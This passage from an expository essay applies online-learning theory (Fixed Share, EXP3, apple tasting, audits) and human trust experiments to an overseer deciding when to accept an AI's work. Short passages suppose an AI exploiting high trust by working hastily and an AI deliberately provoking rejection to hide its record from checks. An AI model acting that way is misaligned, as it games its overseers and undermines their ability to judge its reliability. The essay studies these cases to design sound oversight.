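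Fixed Share also has a Bayesian interpretation. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that Fixed Share with $\alpha = 0$ reduces to an ordinary Bayesian mixture. Under log loss with a learning rate of 1, a positive $\alpha$ corresponds to believing that the best hypothesis may change before any task. A Bayesian overseer can therefore also adapt quickly if its model allows for change.

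### Regret against a changing benchmark

To measure how well an overseer adapts, we need a benchmark that can change its choice. *Shifting regret* compares the overseer with the best sequence of choices that switches at most $k$ times:

$$R_T(k) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t \;-\; \min_{\substack{c_1,\dots,c_T\\ \text{at most } k \text{ switches}}} \;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(c_t),$$

where $\ell_t(c)$ is the loss of option $c$ on task $t$. With $k=0$ this is ordinary regret. In the example, the best sequence with one switch works by hand for 200 tasks and accepts for 160, for an average loss of 60 + 8 = 68. Hedge's shifting regret is therefore about 40, which is the loss from its delay.

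For two options, the theorem in Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gives Fixed Share the guarantee

$$R_T(k) \le \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln 2 + k\ln\frac{2}{\alpha} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right] + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The second term in the brackets is what the switches add to the bound, and each switch adds more when $\alpha$ is small. The third is what sharing weight adds on tasks where no switch happens. Over 1,000 tasks with the best settings, the bound is 68 for one switch and about 133 for five, compared with 18.6 for Hedge against a fixed choice. The overseer needs only a rough idea of how many switches to expect, and doesn't have to work out when they occur, even afterwards.

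The same algorithm also limits *adaptive regret*, the largest ordinary regret over any stretch of consecutive tasks up to a chosen length. For stretches of up to 200 tasks, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound is 26. Hedge exceeds this stricter bound, with a regret of about 39 over the 160 tasks after the change.

These guarantees weaken as changes become more frequent. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' responses in about five hours, so it can release several versions a day. If the better choice changed every 50 tasks, the Fixed Share bound would be about 0.24 per task, nearly as much as the loss from working by hand. But a new version adds to $k$ only if it changes which choice is better, so if every version stays above 70% reliability, the overseer can treat them all as one AI.

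### An AI that learns from the overseer

An AI may also change because of what the overseer does. Cursor's Tab model suggests code edits, and Cursor trains it on whether users accept or reject them. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so one person's choices can hardly affect it, though all its users together can.

When the AI and the overseer both learn, neither faces a fixed opponent, and their strategies need not settle. Game theory can still describe the record they leave. Suppose someone picks a past round at random and privately tells each player what they did in that round. The record is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if neither player could do better on average by deciding beforehand to ignore this information and always make the same choice. It is a *correlated equilibrium* if neither could do better by changing their choice after hearing it. If $a$ is one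 player's choice, $b$ the other's and $U$ the first player's payoff, the two conditions for that player are

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a,b)] \ge \mathbb{E}[U(a',b)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[U(a,b)\mid a] \ge \mathbb{E}[U(a',b)\mid a]$$

for every alternative $a'$.

The first condition is the same as having no regret on the record, and the second is the same as no swap regret. Hartline uses this to show that if both players are no-regret learners, the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If both also have vanishing swap regret, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

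With only two options, vanishing regret and vanishing swap regret are the same condition. Replacing every "by hand" with "accept" is the same as always accepting, so an overseer using Hedge in the running example already has vanishing swap regret. The conditions differ once there is a third option, such as a quick check.

Hartline illustrates both equilibria with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose the first player chose scissors and the second paper in half of the recorded rounds, and the reverse in the other half. Each player averages 0. Always playing rock would also average 0, always playing paper −3.5, and always playing scissors −2.5. The record is a coarse correlated equilibrium because no fixed choice does better. But it isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that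 the other player has scissors and would rather play rock.

Now suppose the players take turns to switch to the best response to the other's last choice.

| Round | First player | Second player | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | scissors | 1 |
| 2 | rock | paper | −1 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 1 |
| 4 | scissors | rock | −1 |
| 5 | paper | rock | 1 |
| 6 | paper | scissors | −1 |

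Round 7 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. Over each cycle both players average 0, whereas any fixed choice would have averaged −2. A player who hears "paper" knows only that the other has rock or scissors with equal probability. Paper then averages 0, rock −2.5 and scissors −3.5, so the player has no reason to change. The same holds for rock and scissors, so the record is a correlated equilibrium even though neither player's strategy ever settles.

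### How trust can cycle

A similar cycle can arise in oversight. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time when it works carefully and 50% of the time when it works hastily. Its training rewards hasty work 0.5 more than careful work if the overseer accepts, and careful work 0.5 more if the overseer does the task by hand and compares the answers. When trust is above 0.5, the AI learns to be hasty. The lead then falls, and trust falls with it, until careful work earns more reward. The AI's record then improves, and trust rises until hasty work earns more again.

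The only equilibrium, where neither side has a reason to change, has trust at 0.5 and the AI working hastily five-ninths of the time, which makes it right exactly 70% of the time. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that FTRL learners generally don't reach such an equilibrium. They study zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and games that can be rescaled into that form, as this one can. When both players adjust in continuous time, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties.

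The proof shows that a measure of how far the players are from equilibrium stays constant as they learn, so they can't get steadily closer. It also shows that learning preserves volume in the space of payoff differences (for the overseer, the lead), so a set of nearby starting points can't shrink to a single point. Each player's average regret still falls in inverse proportion to time, which is faster than the usual guarantee, so low regret is no evidence that trust has settled.

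In the smooth version of the oversight example, trust averages 0.5 over a long period and the AI is right 70% of the time. The overseer loses 0.3 per task, the same as if it had never used the AI. If both sides use Hedge with a learning rate of 0.5, a small swing takes about 75 tasks.

When the players learn in discrete steps, the cycles can get worse. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 result by James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras that Hedge moves away from equilibrium in zero-sum games, towards the extremes. An overseer using Hedge would then swing more and more widely between almost complete trust and almost none.

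*Optimistic Hedge* can damp the swings. It counts the latest outcome twice, as a guess that the next one will be similar. If both players use it with a suitable learning rate and the game has a single equilibrium, their strategies converge to that equilibrium. But Cai and colleagues show that this can take arbitrarily long, even when each player has only two options. In their example, one player's equilibrium strategy almost always picks the same option. That player builds up a large lead for one option, so it takes many rounds to respond when the other player's behaviour changes, and both overshoot the equilibrium. This is the same problem as the 160-task delay after a new version, except that here it recurs.

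Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain the slowness by measuring how much closer each step brings the players to equilibrium. When a strategy is nearly pure, even a large change in the lead hardly alters it, so each step makes little progress. They also prove that in some games the strategies stay far from equilibrium throughout a long stretch. But when each player has two options, the players' combined possible gain from switching is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, in at least one of the first $T$ rounds. An overseer's trust could therefore be far from its equilibrium level even when the overseer has little to gain by changing that trust.

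An optimistic version of gradient descent avoids the worst delays. Cai and colleagues cite a guarantee that what players could gain by switching strategies shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the latest round, not just the best one. This bound doesn't depend on how close the equilibrium is to a pure strategy. However, the guarantee requires both players to use the method, and an overseer usually can't choose how the AI learns.

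## How distrust locks in when outcomes go unseen

So far the overseer has learned whether the AI was right even on tasks the overseer did by hand. In practice it often doesn't, because someone who has just written a summary has little reason to check the AI's version too. If the overseer sees outcomes only for work it accepts, a little early bad luck can make its distrust permanent.

### One early failure

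Suppose the overseer accepts the AI's work as long as the lead is not negative, and the AI is right 90% of the time. If the AI's first error comes on the first task, the lead falls to −0.7; on the second, to −0.4; and on the third, to −0.1. In all three cases the overseer switches to working by hand and sees no more outcomes, so the lead never changes again.

The chance of at least one error in the first three tasks is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Later errors bring the total chance of abandoning this AI to about 30%. An overseer that abandons it loses 0.3 per task instead of 0.1, or about 200 more over 1,000 tasks, and never learns that keeping the AI would have been better. On average, regret is about 60 per 1,000 tasks and grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

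A trial period in which the overseer accepts the first ten pieces of work, whatever happens, lowers the chance of abandoning the AI to about 4%. An AI that is right 75% of the time is also worth using, but it would still fail that trial at least 22% of the time.

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Researchers call follow-the-leader *greedy* in this setting. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews proofs that greedy learners can get permanently stuck on a worse option, even if they start with many samples, are modestly optimistic or update by Bayes' rule. The Bayesian overseer with a uniform prior is an extreme case. It never accepts anything because its initial estimate of the AI's reliability is 50%, below the 70% it requires.

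*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) calls the option that traps the learner a decoy. Here, doing the work by hand is the decoy. It loses 0.3 every time, as the overseer expects, so it never contradicts the overseer's belief that the AI is worse.

### Why over-trust corrects itself and distrust doesn't

Now suppose the AI is right only 60% of the time but gets its first ten tasks right. The lead is then 3, so the overseer trusts the AI too much and keeps accepting its work. The lead falls by 0.1 per task on average, and after about 30 tasks the overseer stops accepting. This mistaken trust adds about 3 to the overseer's loss. The loss from mistaken distrust has no such limit, because the overseer no longer sees the outcomes that would correct it.

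Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and new options, even if they don't dislike risk or novelty. They call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The bias is smaller in learners who learn more slowly or less precisely, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

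*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* proves something similar for a simple rule that moves the learner a fixed fraction of the way towards whichever option has just succeeded. The rule can settle permanently on the worse option, but the chance of this goes to zero as the fraction shrinks.

The bias can arise even if a learner samples less after bad results rather than stopping altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average of all the draws has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time, because a bad start is diluted by fewer later draws. Bayesian learners who allow for sample size are right on average, but Denrell proves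 that with normal distributions most of them still underestimate the mean.

People show the same pattern. In the *Why So Cynical?* experiment, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Participants who learned the outcome regardless of their decision were less cynical than those who learned it only when they chose to trust.

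Denrell also shows that the bias reverses if a learner samples more when its opinion is low. This applies to an overseer that compares its answer with the AI's whenever it works by hand but can't see the flaws in work it accepts, such as a bug that surfaces years later. Suppose the overseer works by hand until the lead is positive, and the AI is right half the time. In half of cases the AI's first result is right, so the overseer starts accepting its work, locks in over-trust, and loses 0.5 per task from then on. An overseer should therefore identify which of its decisions hides the outcome before deciding which mistake to guard against.

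### Apple tasting

David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long studied this kind of feedback under the name *apple tasting*. A learner has to taste or discard each apple. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes. The learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it.

A deterministic learner built for full feedback can be converted to work without it. The conversion assumes that at least one of the learner's candidate rules is always right.

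1. Accept whenever the original learner would accept.
2. When it would reject, accept anyway with a small probability $p$.
3. Update the learner only when an outcome appears.

Suppose that under full feedback the original learner wrongly accepts at most $M_+$ times and wrongly rejects at most $M_-$ times. Under apple tasting, it can repeat each wrong rejection about $1/p$ times before an outcome corrects it. The extra acceptances add at most $pT$ mistakes. The expected total is smallest at $p=\sqrt{M_-/T}$, where it is at most

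$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

A learner that would wrongly accept five pieces of work and wrongly reject one over 1,000 tasks should therefore accept about 3% of the work it would otherwise reject. It then makes at most 68 mistakes instead of 6.

How much the missing feedback matters depends on what the AI is good at. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, prove that when some rule is perfect, the number of mistakes over $T$ rounds either stays bounded, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ or grows like $T$. With full feedback, the $\sqrt{T}$ case doesn't occur. If the AI is right on every kind of task except one, the overseer can accept everything until the first error and make only that one mistake. If the AI is right on only one unknown kind out of very many, the overseer has to keep accepting some reports to find out whether they are right, and its mistakes grow like $\sqrt{T}$. With full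 feedback, it would make at most one mistake in either case.

Until recently, nearly all apple-tasting algorithms were randomised. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the first widely applicable deterministic one. Roughly, the algorithm counts how often it has rejected work that a still-credible adviser would have accepted, and it accepts such work again once those counts are high enough. If some rule is perfect, being deterministic multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by only about $\sqrt{\log T}$. But if the best rule makes $k$ mistakes, the deterministic learner's total can grow like $\sqrt{kT}$, compared with $k+\sqrt{T}$ for a randomised one, ignoring logarithms. When $k$ is a fixed fraction of $T$, as with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the deterministic guarantee is again proportional to $T$.

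The overseer may also be able to choose the order of the tasks. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, find that when some rule is perfect, the number of mistakes can be bounded, grow at most logarithmically, grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, or grow as $T$. Suppose the AI is right on every task below some unknown level of difficulty. If an adversary sets the order and difficulty can vary arbitrarily finely, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to $T$. An overseer that chooses the order can start with the easiest task, accept until the first error and do the rest by hand, making just one mistake. If the AI is good at only one unknown kind of task, choosing the order doesn't help much, and the number of mistakes still grows as about $\sqrt{T}$.

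These results don't yet settle how to use stated confidence under partial feedback. Corvelo Benz and colleagues extend their lower bound to this setting, but they leave open how much alignment between human and AI confidence still speeds up learning.

### Random acceptance and paid audits

The overseer in the running example can protect itself in the same way, by accepting the AI's work on 5% of the tasks it would otherwise do by hand. If the AI failed on its first task, three correct results in a row bring the lead back above zero, which takes about 60 tasks. If the AI is right only half the time, accepting this 5% adds 0.01 per task to the loss.

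*From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) tests this idea on language-model agents that decide whether to call a stored skill and see the reward only if they call it. Randomly overriding some of the agents' decisions to skip a call generally improved predictions of which calls would be useful. The results varied too much to distinguish between similar override rates, and they don't account for the cost of the extra calls.

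An audit gets the same information without relying on the AI's work. The overseer does the task by hand and compares its answer with the AI's, which adds a small loss, say 0.05. Compared with doing the task by hand without an audit, accepting the AI's work changes the expected loss by $0.7-q$, where $q$ is the AI's reliability. The audit therefore adds less loss than accepting does if the AI is right less than 65% of the time. Above 70%, accepting reduces the expected loss, so audits make more sense for an AI that the overseer has good reason to doubt.

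Audits should include some tasks chosen at random, because an overseer that accepts only reports stating high confidence learns little about the rest. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the similar example of bail, where judges learn whether a defendant reoffends only if they release that defendant. In one of the paper's examples, the loss measured on accepted cases alone keeps falling as the decision-maker moves its model all the way to one end of its range.

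### Weighting outcomes by the chance of seeing them

Hedge needs a lead that covers all tasks, including those whose outcomes the overseer never sees. The overseer can estimate this lead by giving each error it sees extra weight to account for the errors it probably missed. Peter Auer and colleagues built the algorithm *EXP3* on this idea.

1. Calculate trust $p$ from the estimated lead with Hedge's formula, and accept with that probability.
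2. If the overseer accepts and the work is wrong, set the estimated loss from accepting to $1/p$. Otherwise set it to 0.
3. Add 0.3 minus this estimate to the estimated lead.

When the AI's work is wrong, the overseer sees the error with probability $p$ and counts it as $1/p$, which averages to 1, so the estimated lead is right on average. While the overseer works by hand, the estimated lead rises by 0.3 per task, so trust gradually recovers until the overseer looks again. An error seen at trust 0.5 subtracts 2 from the estimated lead, and one seen at trust 0.05 subtracts 20.

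A version of Hedge's proof still works because large estimates occur only when trust is low, and then they have little weight in the overseer's decisions. For any sequence of outcomes fixed in advance, expected regret over 1,000 tasks is at most about 39 at the best learning rate (0.036), compared with 18.6 under full feedback.

The guarantee holds only on average, and single estimates can be very large. At trust 0.01, one error subtracts 100 from the lead, which takes 333 tasks to make up. Hartline therefore sets a minimum probability of trying each option. A minimum of 5% would limit the subtraction to 20. His simple proof for two options bounds regret at 0.33 per task after 1,000 tasks, which doesn't help an overseer that can always work by hand at a loss of 0.3 per task. The sharper analysis he cites gives a bound of 0.10. Both bounds assume that the learner doesn't know the loss from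 working by hand until it tries doing so.

Raman and colleagues' apple-tasting algorithm, EXP4.AT, uses the same combination of reweighting and a minimum chance of looking. With $N$ advisers, none of whom need be perfect, its regret is at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N}$. This bound again grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so losing half the feedback changes the constant but not the growth rate.

### How many looks are enough

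Suppose an AI is right either 60% or 80% of the time, and the overseer considers the two equally likely. If the true figure is 80%, each right result raises the log-odds of 80% by $\ln(0.8/0.6)=0.288$ and each wrong one lowers them by $\ln 2=0.693$. The average rise per look is

$$D = 0.8\times 0.288 - 0.2\times 0.693 = 0.092.$$

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two hypotheses. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives bounds for how long such learning takes. If the log-odds have to rise by $\Lambda$ and a single look can raise them by at most $m$, then

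$$\frac{\Lambda}{D}\;\le\;\text{expected number of looks}\;\le\;\frac{\Lambda+m}{D}.$$

Moving from even odds to 95% belief means raising the log-odds by $\ln 19=2.94$, which takes the overseer 32 to 35 looks on average. If the true figure is 60%, it takes 28 to 35. A trial of fixed length needs about 54 looks to keep the chance of error at 5% either way.

An overseer that accepts only 5% of the work needs 640 tasks to get 32 looks. With the 1% floor that worked well under full feedback, it would need 3,200. Telling 69% from 71% would take about 5,700 looks, but a wrong decision in that case adds only 0.01 to regret per task.

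The trial adds nothing to the overseer's expected loss if the two possibilities are equally likely, because accepting and working by hand then have the same expected loss. If the overseer gives the 80% figure a probability of 30%, a trial of 54 tasks adds about 2.2 to its expected loss. After allowing for mistakes, the trial then lowers the expected loss on each later task by 0.025, so it reduces the total if more than about 86 tasks follow.

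### Late and misjudged outcomes

Outcomes can also arrive late. If each outcome takes 20 tasks to appear, the overseer can run 21 copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last task before its next turn. With full feedback, this multiplies the regret bound by $\sqrt{21}$, from 18.6 to 85 over 1,000 tasks.

Delay is worse if it affects only failures. Suppose the AI is right 65% of the time, half of its errors take 100 tasks to surface, and the overseer counts work as right until it learns otherwise. The recorded lead climbs to about 12.5 in the first 100 tasks and stays positive until about task 350, even though the true lead falls from the start. The overseer can avoid this by counting a task only once its outcome is reasonably certain.

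Sometimes the verdict itself is wrong. If a checker misjudges 20% of all work at random, an AI that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 68% of the time, and the overseer rejects it. *Backward correction* undoes this by replacing each verdict $v$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with

$$\frac{v-\rho}{1-2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the checker's error rate. A verdict of "right" then counts as 1.33 and "wrong" as −0.33, and the average is again 0.8. But the corrected verdicts are noisier, so a fixed trial to tell 60% from 80% needs about 174 looks instead of 54.

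The correction works only if the overseer knows the feedback's error rate. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) points out that this rate is unknown for real feedback, and that some kinds of mistake tend to be more common than others. If a checker misses a third of the AI's errors but never rejects correct work, an AI that is right 60% of the time will look right 73% of the time, and the formula above wouldn't fix this. The overseer could estimate how often the checker makes each kind of mistake by testing it on work the overseer already knows to be right or wrong.

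### When a look is worth its cost

The AI may know whether a piece of work is sound, and the overseer may know better how much a failure would matter. In Tong's game, the AI and the human want the same result, but each has private information of this kind. On each round the AI proposes an action and either goes ahead or accepts a penalty to ask first. If it asks, the human can trust it or step in.

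Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that can sense a broken shelf bracket its operator can't see. Retrieving an item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and asking first reduces the payoff by 100. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. The robot expects this and doesn't ask, so the accident happens.

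If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator can infer from the request that she should stop it. Stopping loses nothing here, so asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than a 12% chance (100/840) that she is the kind of operator who would mind the accident. This threshold doesn't depend on how rare hazards are. To step in on her own judgment, the operator would need to think a hazard was at least 34% likely.

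Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents. In this example the robot never topples or drops a load when the shelf is sound, so she can conclude from a single such accident that the hazard is real. If a bracket is broken, each retrieval has a 90% chance of causing one. Stopping the robot produces no outcome that round, as in apple tasting. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore the first request, because the request changes her belief for the next round. Asking then brings the loss of 100 forward by a round, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that she would mind is somewhat higher.

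The case for relying on the AI's requests depends on the AI and the overseer sharing a goal. An AI that benefited from going ahead would have no reason to ask, and one that wanted to hide its record could provoke rejection on purpose. The overseer would then need random checks that the AI can't predict.

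## How people revise their trust in AI advice

Most overseers are people, who don't calculate a lead or choose a learning rate. Researchers can still measure their regret using only a record of their choices and the outcomes.

### Do people keep their regret low?

In the longest experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) had 120 people bid against each other for advertising space in groups of five for 25 minutes, with one auction every second. The experimenters randomly assigned each bidder a fixed value for each click on their ad. A player's regret was the gap between what they earned and what they would have earned by making the best single bid in every auction.

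Regret fell as players gained experience. In the second half of the session it was 10–20% of the best possible earnings, depending on the version of the auction. But it was less than 6% for players with the highest values and more than 50% for those with the lowest, though the difference in coins was smaller because low-value players had little to earn. Values were assigned at random, so differences in skill can't explain the gap. The low-value players' best strategy was to settle for the poor advertising positions, and Nisan and Noti suggest that they kept overbidding out of frustration.

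Players also changed their bids more often as the session went on, even under a payment rule where bidding one's true value is always best.

Evidence from real advertisers is harder to interpret. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, analysed a week of bids from nine accounts on the search engine Bing. They didn't know what a click was worth to each advertiser, so for each ad they picked the value that made regret as small as possible. About 30% of the ads then had almost no regret, and regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly up to 40% of the best possible earnings. These regret estimates are minimums, since the true click values could imply more regret. The accounts changed their bids up to several times an hour, which suggests that software did the bidding, so the results are weak evidence about people.

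An analyst can use the same method to infer an overseer's losses from its choices. Suppose the analyst sees the ten-task record from the first section but doesn't know that working by hand loses 0.3. If that loss is $h$, the overseer's regret is $1.6-6.8h$ when $h$ is below 0.2 and $3.2h-0.4$ when $h$ is above 0.2. Regret is lowest at $h=0.2$, so an analyst who assumed the overseer minimises regret would guess 0.2.

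*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) assumes only that people are more likely to behave in ways with lower regret. The method weights each candidate value by $e^{-\lambda\times\text{regret}}$ and takes the average. In the example, regret rises more slowly above 0.2 than below it, so the average is higher than 0.2. With $\lambda=2$ and candidates from 0 to 1, the average is 0.29, close to the true figure.

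This weaker assumption fits people better, as they seem to tend towards low regret without minimising it. In 108 sessions of simple two-player games, using it reduced the typical error in the inferred payoffs from 3.25 to 2.29. In the two kinds of ad auction, the error fell from 6.26 to 4.22 and from 8.02 to 5.09.

### Trust with and without feedback

Players in those auctions could follow their results continuously, whereas people who ask an AI for advice often never find out whether it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this lack of feedback matters in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

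Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an answer the experimenters had assigned. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how many participants then adopted its answer.

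| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser right on all four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participant unsure | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participant unsure | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, participant confident and correct | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, participant confident and correct | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI, participant usually confident | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
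| 4: human, participant usually confident | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the third experiment, the AI was always wrong on the last question, and participants were on average 95% sure of the right answer. Among those who got feedback, 67% still gave up that answer if the AI had been right before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. A good record made people easier to mislead, as it would any learner that relies on the record. Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference, since the gap between the two rates (38% and 48%) could easily be due to chance.

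The results with feedback give a rough estimate of people's learning rate. The AI disagreed with each participant on two of the first four questions. Suppose keeping one's own answer stands in for working by hand, and a wrong answer loses 1. When the AI and the participant agree, both choices lose the same amount, so only the disagreements change the AI's lead. An AI that was always right ends with a lead of 2, and one that was always wrong with −2. Under Hedge, the odds of following these two AIs differ by a factor of $e^{4\eta}$, whatever the starting trust. The factor was about 12 in the first experiment and 7.6 in the third, which gives learning rates of 0.6 and 0.5.

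Hedge's formula gives rates like these for about 15 to 20 tasks, so people with feedback revised their trust neither very slowly nor very abruptly. Two estimates aren't enough to show that they were using anything like Hedge. Without feedback, the estimated rate is indistinguishable from zero.

People without feedback did notice some errors. When the AI in the second experiment disagreed with them on the early questions, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Yet they rejected particular answers without lowering their trust in the AI that gave them, and by the last question they trusted the always-wrong AI as much as the always-right one.

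Even with feedback, people's opinion of the AI could differ from how they acted on its advice. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them followed it on the last question. Participants also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

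### Starting too high and falling too fast

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term *algorithm aversion* in 2015, after finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person when both make the same mistake. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to advice if they think it comes from an algorithm.

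In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants appeared to trust an AI adviser more than a human one at first, but to lose more of that trust after the same record. On the first question, before the adviser had any record, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Among participants whose adviser was right half the time, the share following the AI fell from 74% to 55% between the first question and the last, while the share following a human fell from 50% to 45%.

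Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their evidence that people lose trust is stronger than their evidence that people don't gain it. In their planned comparison, a perfect record raised trust in the AI only from 83% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI was right more often on the first questions in that comparison than on the last ones. In a later comparison that removed most of this imbalance, trust rose from 74% to 90%.

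Starting with high trust isn't necessarily a mistake. Under Hedge, this means giving the two options unequal starting weights, which full feedback will correct if the AI is poor. Without feedback, the overseer's trust stays where it started.

### Learning what stated confidence means

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied how people learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, then the AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could learn only from the stated confidence.

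Each participant saw one of four kinds of stated confidence from the AI. The AI was right half the time, so a participant who always accepted its claim would have been 50% accurate. One who made the best use of its stated confidence would have been 97% accurate.

| Kind of confidence | Typical level when right | Typical level when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
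| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected almost completely for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence. By the end, they did about as well as people who saw standard confidence, though all three groups remained about 10 percentage points below the best possible accuracy.

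Participants found reversed confidence much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of this group did not get above 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. They had mostly stopped treating high confidence as a good sign, but hadn't learned that it was a bad one. An overseer with a separate copy of Hedge for each confidence level would find reversed confidence no harder to learn than standard confidence.

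Miscalibrated confidence can be more harmful when people have a harder problem to solve. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles with AI advice. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20%, and miscalibrated ones by only 2%. People tended to accept wrong advice when its confidence score was high and to reject correct advice when the score was low. Li and Steyvers' participants had little to consider besides the confidence score and the result, which probably made it easier to learn what the scores meant.

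### The fitted rule is a form of online learning

Li and Steyvers fitted a simple learning rule to their participants' choices. Let $c$ be the AI's stated confidence and $x=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ its log-odds. The person's estimated reliability $v$ for that claim satisfies

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+wx.$$

The number $b$ is the person's baseline estimate and $w$ is how strongly they respond to stated confidence. After seeing the outcome $y$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the person updates both:

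$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha(y-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha(y-v)\,x.$$

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. The person learns in proportion to the surprise $y-v$.

Suppose $b$ and $w$ both start at 0.6, roughly where the participants began, and the learning rate is 0.3. The person estimates that a claim stated with 90% confidence has an 87% chance of being right. If the claim turns out to be wrong, $b$ falls to 0.34 and $w$ to 0.03, and the person gives the next claim stated with 90% confidence a 60% chance of being right. If the wrong claim had been stated with 60% confidence instead, that estimate would have fallen only to 82%.

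With a single learning rate, this rule is online gradient descent on log loss. The slope of the loss is $v-y$ with respect to $b$ and $(v-y)x$ with respect to $w$, and each update moves both numbers down the slope. Since $b$ and $w$ are unbounded, the rule is also equivalent to FTRL with a quadratic penalty, applied to linear approximations of the loss.

The rule therefore comes with a regret guarantee. Compared with the best fixed curve, which has parameters $b^*$ and $w^*$, its total extra log loss is at most

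$$\frac{(b^*-b_1)^2+(w^*-w_1)^2}{2\alpha}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_t(1+x_t^2)(y_t-v_t)^2,$$

where $b_1$ and $w_1$ are the starting values.

The first term depends on how far the best curve is from the starting one. Before rounding, the squared distance in Li and Steyvers' experiment was about 74 for reversed confidence and 129 for overconfidence. People found reversed confidence harder to correct, although distance alone would predict the opposite. In the fitted model, participants who failed with reversed confidence began with similar assumptions to those who succeeded but hardly revised them, because their learning rates for $w$ were very low. After an error by the AI, the rate was 0.015 for those who failed and 0.50 for those who succeeded.

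The guarantee covers the estimates but not the decisions. Li and Steyvers' model assumes that a person with an estimate of 75% says "right" 75% of the time instead of always. The model matched 75% of individual decisions, so it leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained.

### When failures count double

The participants' learning rates depended on whether the AI was right or wrong. In the overconfident group, the fitted rate for $b$ was 0.46 after the AI was wrong and 0.29 after it was right. In the underconfident group, the rates were 0.14 and 0.51. Li and Steyvers suggest that people learn most from the most informative outcomes, such as a confident mistake by an overconfident AI.

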